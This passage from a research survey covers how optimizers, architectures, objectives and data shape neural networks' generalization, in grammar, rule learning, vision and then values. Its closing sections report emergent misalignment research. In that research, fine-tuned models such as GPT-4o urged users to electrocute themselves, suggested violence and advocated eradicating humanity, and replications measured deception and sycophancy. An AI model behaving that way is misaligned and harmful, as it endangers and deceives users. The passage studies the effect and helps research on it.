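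SGD and spectral descent both fitted the 14 trained combinations perfectly. The SGD network also gave the right patterns for the other 35, while the network trained by spectral descent failed on them because it had memorized each trained combination separately. The difference again comes from how fast pathways grow. Under gradient descent, a pathway that serves all the trained combinations grows faster than a pathway that serves only one, because each combination it serves contributes to its gradient. Spectral descent resizes the update, which removes this difference in speed.

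The third experiment used a small transformer with two layers and two attention heads per layer (heads are attention calculations that run in parallel). It had to continue sequences that move around a circle of eight numbers in equal skips. For example, a skip of 2 gives 1, 3, 5, 7, 1, and a skip of −2 gives 7, 5, 3, 1, 7. The training skips were 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, which include both directions for 1 and 3 but only the forward direction for 2. When trained with SGD, the transformer handled −2 nearly as well as 2, but when trained with Muon it did badly on −2, even though it had learned the training skips. The SGD solution depended mostly on one head, whereas the Muon solution used both about equally. This fits a proof in the same paper, for a simplified kind of attention, that gradient descent develops the heads one after another and spectral descent develops them all at once. The result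 also held with three or four heads, and with −1 as the missing skip.

If honesty worked like the seven formats, a successor trained with Muon could learn to be honest about medicine and honest about software as separate habits, with no common rule to apply to a new subject. But the experiments are a weak basis for predicting this. Each took minutes on one graphics card, and the transformer lacked parts that real ones have. When Dragutinović and colleagues added either layer normalization or the feed-forward part of each layer, which processes positions separately, SGD failed on the missing skip too. SGD also failed with cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for language models, and struggled with smaller attention heads.

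SGD is also not the realistic alternative, because developers don't know how to keep large training runs stable with it. They choose between Muon and variants of Adam, and both Adam and AdamW also failed on the missing skip. In a simplified setting, an idealized Adam follows exactly the same path as spectral descent. So a developer who moves from Adam to Muon may give up much less simplicity bias than the comparison with SGD suggests. Some difference may remain, since Dragutinović and colleagues cite experiments in which GPT-2 models trained and fine-tuned with Muon memorized more than models trained with Adam or SGD.

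### Muon as engineers run it

Three papers from October 2026 complicate the contrast. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, ask why Muon works so well if it lacks the simplicity bias that many researchers credit for deep learning's success. In practice, each step measures the gradient on a small batch of examples, so it differs randomly from the true gradient, and they argue that this noise explains Muon's performance.

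If two components have true gradients of 0.4 and 0.1, Muon treats both as +1 when there is no noise. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 turns the stronger component negative about 35% of the time and the weaker one about 46% of the time. On average, the first then moves by 0.31 per step and the second by 0.08, a ratio close to the four to one that gradient descent would give.

For the two-layer network, Jacobs and Burkholz derive the average path when the noise is strong:

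dσ/dt = √σ·(s − σ)

Under this equation the learning time is proportional to 1/√s, so a component of strength 4 takes half as long to learn as a component of strength 1. It takes roughly a quarter as long under gradient descent and twice as long under noiseless spectral descent. With noise, stronger components are again learned first, though the difference in timing is smaller than under gradient descent. This difference grows in networks with more layers. In a related model, gradient descent is biased toward solutions with few nonzero coefficients. Muon with noise has a milder version of this bias, and the two match only as the number of layers grows without limit.

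Evidence from real architectures is mixed on how much batch size affects effective rank (roughly, the number of components that contribute substantially). In an image transformer trained on ImageNet, smaller batches gave a lower effective rank. In one part of the attention calculation, it rose by about 42% from the smallest batches to the largest. In a language model with 162 million weights, quadrupling the batch size raised the total effective rank by only 0.6%, or 0.3% when the learning rate rose with the batch size. These measurements don't show how the models treat inputs unlike their training data.

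Small batches also didn't help Muon in the earlier experiments. Dragutinović and colleagues used batches of 64 images in the digit task and, with spectral descent, batches of 14 examples in the seven-format task. The mathematical result holds only when the noise is large compared with the gradient, and those simple tasks may have produced too little noise. Batch size is still one of the settings that determine a model's inductive bias, and engineers usually choose it to use their chips efficiently.

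Muon's numerical shortcuts also matter. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) studies the version used in practice. Before the polynomial rounds, this version divides the gradient by the gradient's overall size plus a small constant, normally 10⁻⁷, to avoid division by zero. Late in training, the gradient can become much smaller than this constant, which makes the result of the division tiny. The polynomial does little more than multiply tiny inputs by a fixed number, so Muon then becomes ordinary gradient descent.

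A problem with one training example, whose two features have strengths 2 and 1, shows the effect. Gradient descent reaches weights in the ratio 2 to 1, while idealized Muon reaches equal weights. Both classify the example correctly, but they give opposite answers on a new input whose features are 1 and −1.5. Weights of 2 and 1 give a score of 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and weights of 1 and 1 give 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Wu and colleagues prove that practical Muon reaches the gradient-descent solution. If the small constant is zero, five rounds of the standard polynomial lead to a third solution, in which the weaker feature gets the larger weight.

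The proof covers linear classifiers trained on the full dataset at every step, in the limit of infinite training. A language model's loss never gets near zero, so its gradients may never shrink enough for the constant to dominate. Wu and colleagues leave open whether anything similar happens late in large training runs. But their result shows that a constant added only to keep the arithmetic stable can change which solution is learned.

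Li and colleagues describe a case in which it helps that Muon learns common and rare patterns at more similar rates. Their model learns facts such as the capital of France, where the answer depends on a subject (France) and a relation (capital). When there are more subjects than relations, each subject appears less often in training, and gradient descent learns the subjects later. With 64 subjects and 16 relations, the subjects take about twice as long to learn as the relations, as the theory predicts from √(64/16) = 2. For part of its training, such a model would have learned to recognize that a question asks for a capital, but not which country's. Under spectral descent, subjects and relations take about equally long to learn, and the remaining errors also disappear much faster. With an idealized Adam, the order depends on how the words are encoded as numbers and can reverse.

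Li and colleagues see no conflict between their results and the failures that Dragutinović and colleagues found. Their test measures recall of facts from the training data, so a model does better by learning everything. The missing skip and the 35 unseen combinations test whether a rule extends to new cases. A model needs both abilities to learn human values, because it has to remember many exceptions and also apply a general rule to cases that nobody wrote down. Neither optimizer has an obvious advantage at doing both.

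### Equal error, different functions

Two optimizers may seem to learn different solutions only because one has got further in the same training time. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, check for this by comparing networks at equal training loss. On artificial tasks, this removed most of the effect of the learning rate, but not the effect of an exponent that controls how strongly an Adam-like optimizer evens out its step sizes. On a standard image collection, a higher exponent lowered the loss on most images but could raise it on the hardest ones, and the average loss would hide this trade-off. A similar trade-off in an AI's values could be harmful if mistakes do the most damage in hard cases.

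In a larger test, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026, *Same Error, Different Function*) trained networks to predict how much the prices of large American stocks would fluctuate the next day. They paired four architectures, including an LSTM and a transformer, with three optimizers (SGD, Adam and Muon) and ran each of the 12 combinations 13 times. The average errors on 564,795 held-out observations were nearly the same, and 59 of the 66 pairs of combinations showed no statistically significant difference. A simple linear formula did slightly better than all the networks.

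The predictions themselves were less alike. Cortesi and colleagues retrained the networks with different optimizers, using identical starting weights and the same data order. In 11 of 12 comparisons between two optimizers on one architecture, the predictions differed 1.3 to 7.8 times as much as they did between repeated runs with a single optimizer. The gap between two networks' predictions was 5% to 17% of the typical forecasting error, while their error sizes differed by less than 0.7% of it. The LSTMs trained with Adam relied mainly on recent days, while those trained with Muon also gave weight to a band of days further back. When the researchers used the forecasts to choose stocks, the amount of trading varied by up to 58% between portfolios with similar risk-adjusted returns before costs.

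Stock prices are a good place to find such differences, because most of their movement is noise and many functions fit them about equally well. A developer who compares two successors by their benchmark scores could likewise miss differences in what they learned. Changing the optimizer moved the predictions further than repeating a run did in all but one of the 12 comparisons, Adam against Muon on the transformer. That comparison is the closest of the 12 to the choice language-model developers face, although a small forecasting network is a poor stand-in for a language model.

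## Do these biases produce human-like generalization in language, rules and vision?

Two networks with the same test error can compute different functions, so it matters whether training produces the function that people would have learned. This is hard to test for values, because people disagree about the right answers. It is easier to test for grammar, simple rules and object recognition, where researchers can give people and networks a question that their training leaves open, and most people will answer it the same way. Generalization is human-like if the network gives the answer that most people would give after the same training. Matching the training is a problem in nearly every experiment below, because networks usually get far more of it than people do, and of a different kind.

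### Which verb moves in a question

English speakers turn "My walrus does move" into "Does my walrus move?" by moving the auxiliary verb "does" to the front. Someone who heard only simple sentences could infer either of two rules. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. The hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause, so it depends on how the words group into phrases. For "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", the linear rule gives "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?" and the hierarchical rule gives "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?"

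Children learn the hierarchical rule, although they rarely hear a sentence that would rule out the linear one. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that such sentences make up less than 0.1% of what adults say to children, and an experiment in which children from the age of four years and seven months consistently used the hierarchical rule. Noam Chomsky argued from cases like this that people have an innate bias towards hierarchical syntax, an argument that linguists call the poverty of the stimulus.

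McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, gave recurrent networks the same choice. The networks learned to copy artificial sentences or turn them into questions, with a 75-word vocabulary. In training, clauses such as "who doesn't sing" followed the subject only in the copying task, so every training question fit both rules. The researchers then measured how often the networks began new questions with the auxiliary that the hierarchical rule selects. They tried three kinds of recurrent unit, including the LSTM and the related GRU, and varied how the network that wrote the output attended to the input. The table gives medians over 100 random starts.

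| Recurrent unit | No attention | Attention by position | Attention by content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Failed on ordinary sentences | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| GRU | 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| LSTM | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

None of these features has an obvious connection with grammar, yet they reversed the outcome, and attention by content helped the simple unit but hurt the GRU. McCoy and colleagues traced part of the gap between GRUs and LSTMs to the range of values each can store. A GRU keeps its internal values between −1 and 1, while the values in an LSTM's memory can grow without limit, which makes it easy to count words and so find a rule based on position. When they limited the LSTM's memory in the same way, its score rose from 0.05 to 0.43. The simple unit with attention by content scored anywhere from 0.17 to 0.90, depending on the random seed.

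A second task showed that even the best of these networks had no general preference for hierarchy. The networks had to put "my zebra by the yaks swam" into the present tense, and they could make the verb agree with the subject ("swims") or with the nearest noun ("swim"). Every network in the table that had learned the task used the nearest noun almost every time. Only a network that processed each sentence along the branches of its grammatical tree preferred the hierarchical rule in both tasks, with scores of 0.99 and 0.94. When it was given wrong trees, its scores fell to 0.05 and 0.07. An ordinary GRU that received the correct structure as brackets in the text scored 0.35 and 0.00.

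McCoy and colleagues concluded that human-like syntax may require an architecture with syntactic structure built in. The next year, *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) extended the negative result to transformers. The third premise of the anchor argument is that today's biases fill the gaps roughly as people would. If these had been the only results, that premise would have failed in one of the easiest cases to check.

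### The objective changes the answer

All these networks learned only to produce the right output for a given input. A language model also learns to predict the input itself, word by word. Its loss for a sentence pair is

loss = −Σ log p(wordᵢ | word₁, …, wordᵢ₋₁)

If a statement and its question together contain 21 words and symbols, the sum has 21 terms. McCoy and colleagues used sequence-to-sequence training, which keeps only the last ten terms, those for the question.

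In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers from scratch with five objectives on five grammatical tasks. Nearly all the models scored close to 100% on sentences like those in training. On sentences that separated the two rules, only the models trained on language modelling did well in every task. Even these averaged about 76% in question formation over five seeds, with some runs reaching 100% and others doing much worse. GRUs trained as language models also generalized hierarchically in question formation, but GRUs trained with the sequence-to-sequence objective did not. So the earlier failure of recurrent networks was at least partly due to their objective.

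The closest comparison used the same kind of transformer with the same left-to-right attention but left the input out of the loss. The best version of this variant averaged 60% on English question formation and generalized perfectly in three of five runs. Some versions matched full language modelling on German question formation and on turning active sentences into passive ones. Predicting the input therefore helps, but it isn't always necessary.

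Why would predicting more words favour the more complicated rule? Ahuja and colleagues suggest that the hierarchical rule is more complicated only when one looks at a single decision. A language model has to account for every word in the data, and a grammar built from phrases can reuse the same phrase as subject or object, where a linear grammar needs separate rules for each position. They tested this on verb agreement by comparing grammars with Bayes' rule:

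P(grammar | data) ∝ P(data | grammar) · P(grammar)

A grammar is simpler here if it has fewer symbols and rules, and each added symbol or rule lowers its prior, P(grammar). The training data contained either 120 sentence types (patterns such as determiner, singular noun, verb) or 12. Besides the hierarchical and linear grammars, the comparison included a flat grammar, which lists every sentence type, and a one-state grammar, which lets any word follow any other. The numbers below are logarithms, so values closer to zero are better.

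| Grammar | Prior, 120 types | Fit to data, 120 types | Total, 120 types | Total, 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | −367 | −639 | −1006 | −203 |
| Linear | −619 | −616 | −1235 | −220 |
| Flat | −4567 | −574 | −5141 | −311 |
| One-state | −58 | −2297 | −2355 | −172 |

With 120 types, the linear grammar fits slightly better (by 23), but its description is much longer (by 252) because it needs 63 rules and the hierarchical grammar needs only 38. The hierarchical grammar therefore has the better total score. With 12 types, the one-state grammar scores best, because the data have too little variety for added structure to improve the fit by more than it lengthens the description. Transformers trained on 50,000 sentences of each kind showed a matching pattern. They chose the hierarchical verb almost every time after training on the varied data, but had no preference between the two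 rules after training on the uniform data.

This supports the idea that a bias towards simplicity can lead to human-like generalization, but the evidence comes from two datasets and a handful of grammars. It is also a correlation, which doesn't show that transformers weigh grammars in this way. A bias towards few symbols and rules favours hierarchy when the data is varied and the network must predict all of it, but it may favour something else if either condition changes.

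The losing rule doesn't disappear from the network. Ahuja and colleagues took a half-trained transformer that applied the hierarchical rule 30% of the time and switched off some of its attention heads, without changing any weights. Switching off one set of heads left a subnetwork that always followed the hierarchical rule, and switching off another left one that never did. Both subnetworks could still be found for the rest of training. When the researchers added 10,000 examples that fit only the hierarchical rule to the original 100,000, they no longer found a subnetwork that followed the linear rule. Adding a modest number of decisive examples therefore seems to have removed the unwanted rule, which the bias alone had not done.

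Other sentences in the training data can also determine which rule a transformer learns. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) reports that transformers adopt the hierarchical rule when the data contains enough sentences with a clause in the middle, like the one about the walrus who doesn't sing, even though every question in training remains ambiguous. Separate runs tend to learn one rule or the other, and *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) studies this split using 80 random seeds for each setting. An average score of 75% can therefore come from a group of models in which hardly any scores near 75%.

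### Grammar from ordinary text

Artificial sentences make the choice clear, but real language models learn from ordinary text. *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences* (Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2026) adapts an experiment first done with people. Volunteers learn one-modifier phrases in an invented language, equivalent to "dogs two" and "dogs fluffy", and then have to combine the modifiers. They prefer to keep the adjective nearest the noun, as in "two fluffy dogs", even when their native language has a different order.

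To test language models, Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld took 100 million words and symbols of English Wikipedia and rewrote each noun phrase that had several of these modifiers to keep only one. Transformers trained on this text, with 52, 110 and 350 million weights, preferred the human-like order in 76%, 73% and 70% of test pairs. In the text, adjectives are more strongly associated with particular nouns than numbers are. This is the obvious explanation for the preference, but it predicted the models' choices hardly better than chance, with 52% to 54% agreement.

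People's preference is usually strongest for a demonstrative with an adjective ("these fluffy dogs"), but the models' preference was weakest there, a difference that doesn't show in the averages. The models' preference was strongest for a demonstrative with a number ("these two dogs"), where the smallest model was right 94% of the time. English text may also contain indirect clues to the order that are missing from a small invented language, so the experiment doesn't isolate a bias of the transformer.

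In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how much such clues matter. They examined 15 grammatical phenomena, such as the preference for "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" over the same sentence with "herself". For each phenomenon, they set aside the sentences that showed it directly, then used the model's gradients to estimate which of the remaining sentences most affected its preference. They removed the top 60,000 (about 2.5% of the text) and retrained the model from the same starting weights.

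Removing the influential sentences for a phenomenon lowered accuracy on it more than removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency, for all 15 phenomena and all five models. The median extra loss was about 12 percentage points, and the largest was 44. Removing the influential sentences for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on another by a median of only 0.3 points. These sentences matched parts of the phenomenon's grammatical structure at a median of 4.7 times the rate of the random ones, while their vocabulary was only slightly closer to that of the test sentences. The largest losses are harder to interpret because they came from constructions that the models had never learned well.

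Given these results, much of the credit for human-like generalization shifts from the learner to the data, but not all of it. A learner can use a sentence with one construction as evidence about another only if it connects the two. Dai and colleagues tested only one transformer design, and a different architecture might draw on other sentences or miss the connection.

A preference learned from data may also be tied to that data. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026), transformers were trained on one language and then on English text without the sentences that reveal hierarchical agreement. Only some of the models had seen such sentences in the first language. When that language was also English, seeing them raised accuracy on controlled English tests from 56.0% to 61.5% (guessing gives 50%). The gain was 1.7 points with German, 1.0 with Russian and 0.5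 with Japanese. When Yamaguchi and colleagues used English in both stages but gave its words new code numbers in the second, the transfer failed. The models had learned something about agreement between familiar words but very little about hierarchy in general.

Children also need much less text than neural networks. Yang and colleagues trained transformers, LSTMs and simple word-counting models on between 10 and 100 million words, chosen to resemble what children hear and read. After only 10 million words, the neural networks scored above chance on four classic grammatical phenomena, including question formation, which counts against the claim that learning them requires innate syntax. But the networks improved more slowly than children as the input grew, although this comparison is rough because children and models took different tests. Adding three biases inspired by human cognition improved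 the models' grammar overall but did not consistently help with the four phenomena.

In language, then, the objective and the data explain more of the human-like behaviour than the transformer's design does. McCoy and colleagues' networks show that architecture can still reverse the generalization a network learns when the objective constrains it only weakly.

### Memory or a rule

People and networks have rarely done the same task under nearly the same conditions. *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks* (Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield, 2026) is an exception. It tested 530 people across several experiments. On each trial, a person saw a picture in the middle of a ring of seven pictures and seven numbers, and had to press the correct digit. That digit was always three steps clockwise from the matching picture in the ring. Nobody told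 the participants this rule, but they found out the correct answer after every trial.

Participants could answer correctly throughout training either by finding the three-step rule or by memorizing which digit belonged to which picture. Afterwards, a test with new pictures showed who had found the rule, and a test with familiar pictures but no copy in the ring showed who had memorized the answers.

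Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield varied how often pictures repeated. The k-th most common picture appeared with a probability proportional to 1/k^α. At α = 0, nearly every one of the 150 training trials had a new picture. At α = 4, a single picture appeared in 139 of them. People who saw varied pictures scored 86% with new pictures and 7% on the memory test, where guessing gives 10%. People who saw mostly one picture scored 17% with new pictures and 97% on the memory test. Both people and small transformers switched from the rule to memory at around α = 1.

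When half the training trials were varied and half were repetitive, 31 of 50 transformers and 17 of 50 people learned both strategies. The transformers and people also solved the task in similar steps. When the researchers blurred the screen and let people uncover it with the mouse, those who knew the rule looked for the matching picture and then moved to the number three steps on. In the transformer, one attention head linked each picture to its number and another found the match. But the transformer linked all seven pairs at once, while people looked up only the pair they needed.

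The order of training affected people and transformers even more differently. People who saw the varied trials first and the repetitive ones second kept the rule and also memorized the common pictures. People who saw the same trials in reverse order were worse at the rule and no better at remembering. In either order, transformers learned the strategy that suited the first half and then lost it in the second. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield are unsure how general this effect of order is, and they caution that results from such a simple task may not carry over to the classroom. The transformers' forgetting is the kind that Pascanu and colleagues reduced by changing the optimizer, but the transformers here were trained only with Adam.

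Architecture mattered more here than it did in grammar. LSTMs and plain feed-forward networks of similar size also learned the training trials, but none learned to use the ring effectively on new pictures. Other studies have trained such networks to do this under special conditions, so attention seems to make the rule easier to find but isn't strictly necessary. Among networks with attention, the mix of examples determined which strategy they used.

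However, each person had at most 150 training trials, while each transformer had 640,000 (5,000 steps of 128 trials). The adults had also spent their lives looking for rules, and they were told that one existed. The experiment shows only that people and transformers react to repetition in similar ways, not that they learn alike in general.

### Shape and texture

In most photographs of cats, both the outline and the fur identify the animal, so a network can learn to recognize cats by either. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made images in which the two conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. When people named one of the two animals, they chose the one that matched the outline about 96% of the time. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network (one that applies the same small filters across the image), did so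 22% of the time. Three other convolutional networks ranged from 17% to 43%.

The architecture could also learn to rely on shape. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the training photographs in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless as a cue, and ResNet-50 then chose shape about 81% of the time. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that the texture preference also depends on how the training images are altered. Engineers often train on random crops of each photograph, and a crop may show plenty of fur but no complete outline. Cropping increased the texture preference, while blurring the images and distorting their colours reduced it.

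Larger models later closed much of the gap. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues, 2023) reported that a model trained on billions of images chose shape 87% of the time. In *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) used image generators to classify pictures by testing which label best helped the generator reconstruct the image. One of the generators chose shape 99% of the time. These models differ from ResNet-50 in architecture, data, size and sometimes objective, so the figures don't show which change mattered most. They do show that the preference for texture, which looked like a basic trait of neural networks in 2019, was specific to particular training recipes. Results for models that combine vision with language are less settled. In *Are Vision Language Models Texture or Shape Biased and Can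 We Steer Them?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) moved the share of shape choices between 49% and 72% just by rewording the prompt.

The evidence for architecture's influence is stronger when networks are compared with the brain. *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo* (Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner, 2025) measured how well networks with no pretraining could predict activity in the visual cortex of monkeys and people looking at pictures. Convolutional networks predicted this activity better as the researchers added filters, provided that the networks also pooled neighbouring parts of the image. Similar expansion did little for other architectures, including transformers. This suggests that part of the convolutional networks' resemblance to cortex exists before training.

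A resemblance of this kind doesn't guarantee human-like choices. ResNet-50 is also convolutional, but after training on ordinary photographs it classified images by texture, such as fur, rather than by shape. Training data had a larger effect than architecture on which of the two it used, even though the architecture started with this resemblance.

### Failures that people don't share

Matching people on average leaves room for strange exceptions. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed a photograph of a panda so slightly that no one could see the difference, and a network labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence. Researchers call such an image an adversarial example. Part of the explanation is simple arithmetic. Suppose a network adds up its inputs xᵢ with weights wᵢ. If an attacker shifts every input by a tiny amount ε in whichever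 direction raises the sum, the total changes by

ε · Σ|wᵢ|

A small colour photograph has about 150,000 inputs, so very small shifts can add up to a large one.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the networks are also picking up real information. They altered images until a network misclassified them, labelled each image with the wrong class the network had given it, and trained a new network only on these images. The labels looked like nonsense to people, but the new network did well on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. The altered images must therefore have contained patterns that people can't see but that help predict what a picture shows. Training rewards accuracy, whether or not people can see the patterns that produce it.

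Later work narrowed the gap but did not close it. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached 74% accuracy under a standard attack on small images. They estimated that with more computing power, accuracy would level off near 90%. Human accuracy levels off at about the same point, because some attacks change an image so much that its original label no longer fits.

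Language models can learn a fact in one direction and fail to recall it in the other. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained models on invented facts, such as that a certain person composed a certain piece. The models could complete the sentence when given the person's name, but when asked who composed the piece, they were no more likely to give the right name than a random one. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent correctly 79% of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. People also find some things harder to recall backwards, such as the alphabet, but someone who has just learned who wrote a tune can usually name the composer from the tune and the tune from the composer.

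The models answer correctly when the fact is in the prompt, so the problem is in what they store during training, not in their logic. Learning to predict the next word makes B more likely after A, but the objective doesn't train the reverse. Diffusion language models learn to fill in words hidden at random anywhere in a text, so they sometimes have to recover A from B. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could give the line before or after a given line of a famous Chinese poem. Its diffusion model, LLaDA, scored about six percentage points lower backwards than forwards, while GPT-4o scored 48 points lower. GPT-4o still knew far more of the lines than LLaDA in the forward direction, and the two models also differ in size and data, so this is not a controlled test. But since LLaDA is also a transformer, the result suggests that the training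 objective causes most of the reversal curse.

### Human limits

In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Tom Griffiths (2020) proposes that much of what is distinctive about human thought comes from three constraints. People have only one lifetime to learn in, so they need strong inductive biases to learn from few examples. Each person has a single brain with limited computing power, so people choose carefully what to think about and break large problems into smaller ones. And people can't copy the contents of one brain into another, so they depend on language, teaching and culture to build on what others have learned.

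AI systems have much looser limits. They can learn from more text than anyone could read, developers can add processors, and one system can receive an exact copy of another's weights. Griffiths argues that machines therefore need not solve the same problems in the same way as people. The ring experiment fits this account well. People found the three-step rule in 150 trials or fewer and looked up one pair at a time, whereas the transformers needed many more trials and had no reason to limit their lookups.

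The hierarchical rule in grammar is harder for this account to explain, because transformers learn it without any of the human limits. One reply is that those limits have already shaped the data. People with limited memories and a need to communicate made the languages that the models learn from, and a learner that compresses such a language well may recover some of its makers' habits. Models could then pick up human-like generalization from human-written text. This would fit the experiments on indirect evidence, though none of them tests the idea directly. It would also help little in situations the text doesn't cover, or when a system learns mainly from something other than people's words.

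## Do they produce human-like generalization of values?

The grammar experiments were possible because there were agreed correct answers. Values in general have no such agreed answers, but researchers can still ask questions on which almost everyone agrees, such as whether to advise a bored stranger to take an electric shock. They can also train a model on one kind of behavior and measure how far the effect spreads. Research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly in many others, uses both methods.

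### From insecure code to bad conduct

Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o, a finished language model, on examples of an assistant writing code with security holes that the user had not asked for. They first reported the results in 2025 and published them in *Nature* in January 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. In response to questions that had nothing to do with programming, the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated the eradication of humanity, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026).

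*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and that it did not appear after training on secure code or on insecure code framed as educational. The educational examples also contained security holes, so the holes alone can't explain the effect. It seems to depend on what the examples imply about the assistant that wrote them.

Few people would generalize this way. A programmer paid to write bad code might become careless or cynical, but probably wouldn't start recommending violence. Yet someone reading a novel about a programmer who secretly sabotages his customers would expect him to lie about other things too. A language model learns from text to make such predictions about characters, and fine-tuning may lead it to apply them to its own answers. In that case, the model would be following a human-like expectation about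 a character, even though few people would behave that way themselves.

Later experiments got similar results from bad medical advice, risky financial advice and even unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. In late 2025, Betley and colleagues described a wider effect in *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*. Their training data included facts that were individually harmless but together implied a persona, and the narrow behaviour in the data again generalized more broadly. Training data can therefore affect a model's behaviour in ways its developers did not intend, even if the data contains nothing harmful.

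### Why the general lesson is easier to learn

A model fine-tuned only on bad medical advice could learn just to give bad medical advice or to behave badly in general, since both rules fit the training data. Ordinary fine-tuning tends to produce the general rule, and *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) examines why. To get the narrow rule, a trainer has to discourage the bad behavior from spreading, for example by penalizing changes to the model's answers to unrelated questions.

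Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that Soligo and colleagues found the general solution to be the more efficient and more stable of the two. Efficiency is how low the training loss gets for a given norm, the overall size of the weight change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and stability is how little the loss rises when someone disturbs the learned weights. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) mentions that the general solution also has more influence on text like that of the model's original training.

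The two-weight model of truth and approval, with new labels, shows why efficiency matters. Let G be 1 whenever a question gives the model a chance to answer badly, and let M be 1 only if the question is also about medicine. The model's tendency to answer badly is

score = 2·g·G + m·M

where g and m are the changes that fine-tuning makes. The factor 2 assumes that the model already represents "bad answer" more strongly than "bad medical answer". Training uses only medical questions and rewards a score of 1, so every solution with 2g + m = 1 fits.

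| Solution | g | m | Norm | Score on a question about money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| General only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Gradient descent from zero | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.8 |

The general solution needs half as large a change as the narrow one. Gradient descent, which starts at zero and stops as soon as the data fits, finds the mixture of the two with the smallest norm, which is mostly general. The example leaves out nearly everything about a real network, but it shows that the result depends on the factor 2. If the model represented bad medical answers more strongly, the same optimizer would find a mostly narrow solution.

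Soligo and colleagues' work is valuable because it measures an inductive bias about values directly, without an analogy from grammar or pictures. The bias is a form of simplicity bias, with simplicity measured by the size of the weight change rather than by program length or sensitivity. The model had already been trained on a great deal of human text, so the comparison alone doesn't show how much of the bias comes from the transformer, how much from the optimizer and how much from the text.

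Zhang and colleagues looked for a learning-rate schedule that would avoid the general solution. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, using several patterns of rising and falling learning rate. No schedule gave clearly better behaviour on other topics at the same or lower training loss, and the apparent differences shrank as they asked the models more questions. The runs may all have reached the same low point of the loss, or different low points with the same problem.

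### Replication across models

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested each result for eight kinds of misconduct, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They left out test questions from the same subject area as the training data. Because models differ in how often they misbehave before fine-tuning, the researchers measured the change as a share of the room left for it:

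Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

For example, if deception rises from 60% to 77% of answers, Δ is 0.17/0.40, or about 0.43. For 12 of the datasets, control models trained on the same prompts with good answers had a Δ near zero.

Average Δ ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to size. Ministral's score may partly reflect damage to its abilities, since it also lost almost seven percentage points on general tests. Insecure code had a weaker effect here than in the first reports. Averaged over the eight models, it produced no misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' original eight questions, although discrimination on the longer test rose by 0.18.

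The model with the lowest score, Qwen3.8-27B, is the most relevant to a change of architecture. It is a hybrid that uses full attention in only 16 of its 64 layers and a state-space method, which carries a running memory, in the other 48. Its rate of misaligned answers barely changed, from 13.5% to 13.7%. The architecture may explain this, but so may the training method. Domingues and colleagues trained all the models with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to some of them. In the hybrid, these additions did not touch the parts of the 48 layers that pass information between positions, so too much of the network may have been left unchanged. Something about recent training could also be responsible, since Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, which had the next lowest score (0.079), are the two newest models in the study.

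This confounded result is the closest thing to a test on another architecture. No known study compares optimizers, such as Adam and Muon, on emergent misalignment. The replications therefore show that the effect appears in many transformers, but not whether a successor with a different architecture or optimizer would generalize the same way.

Small features of the training data can greatly affect how a model generalizes. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote datasets in a different format while keeping their content. For instance, a user's question about blood donation became a request to complete a function. Models trained on the code format showed misalignment about half as often as models trained on the advice format.

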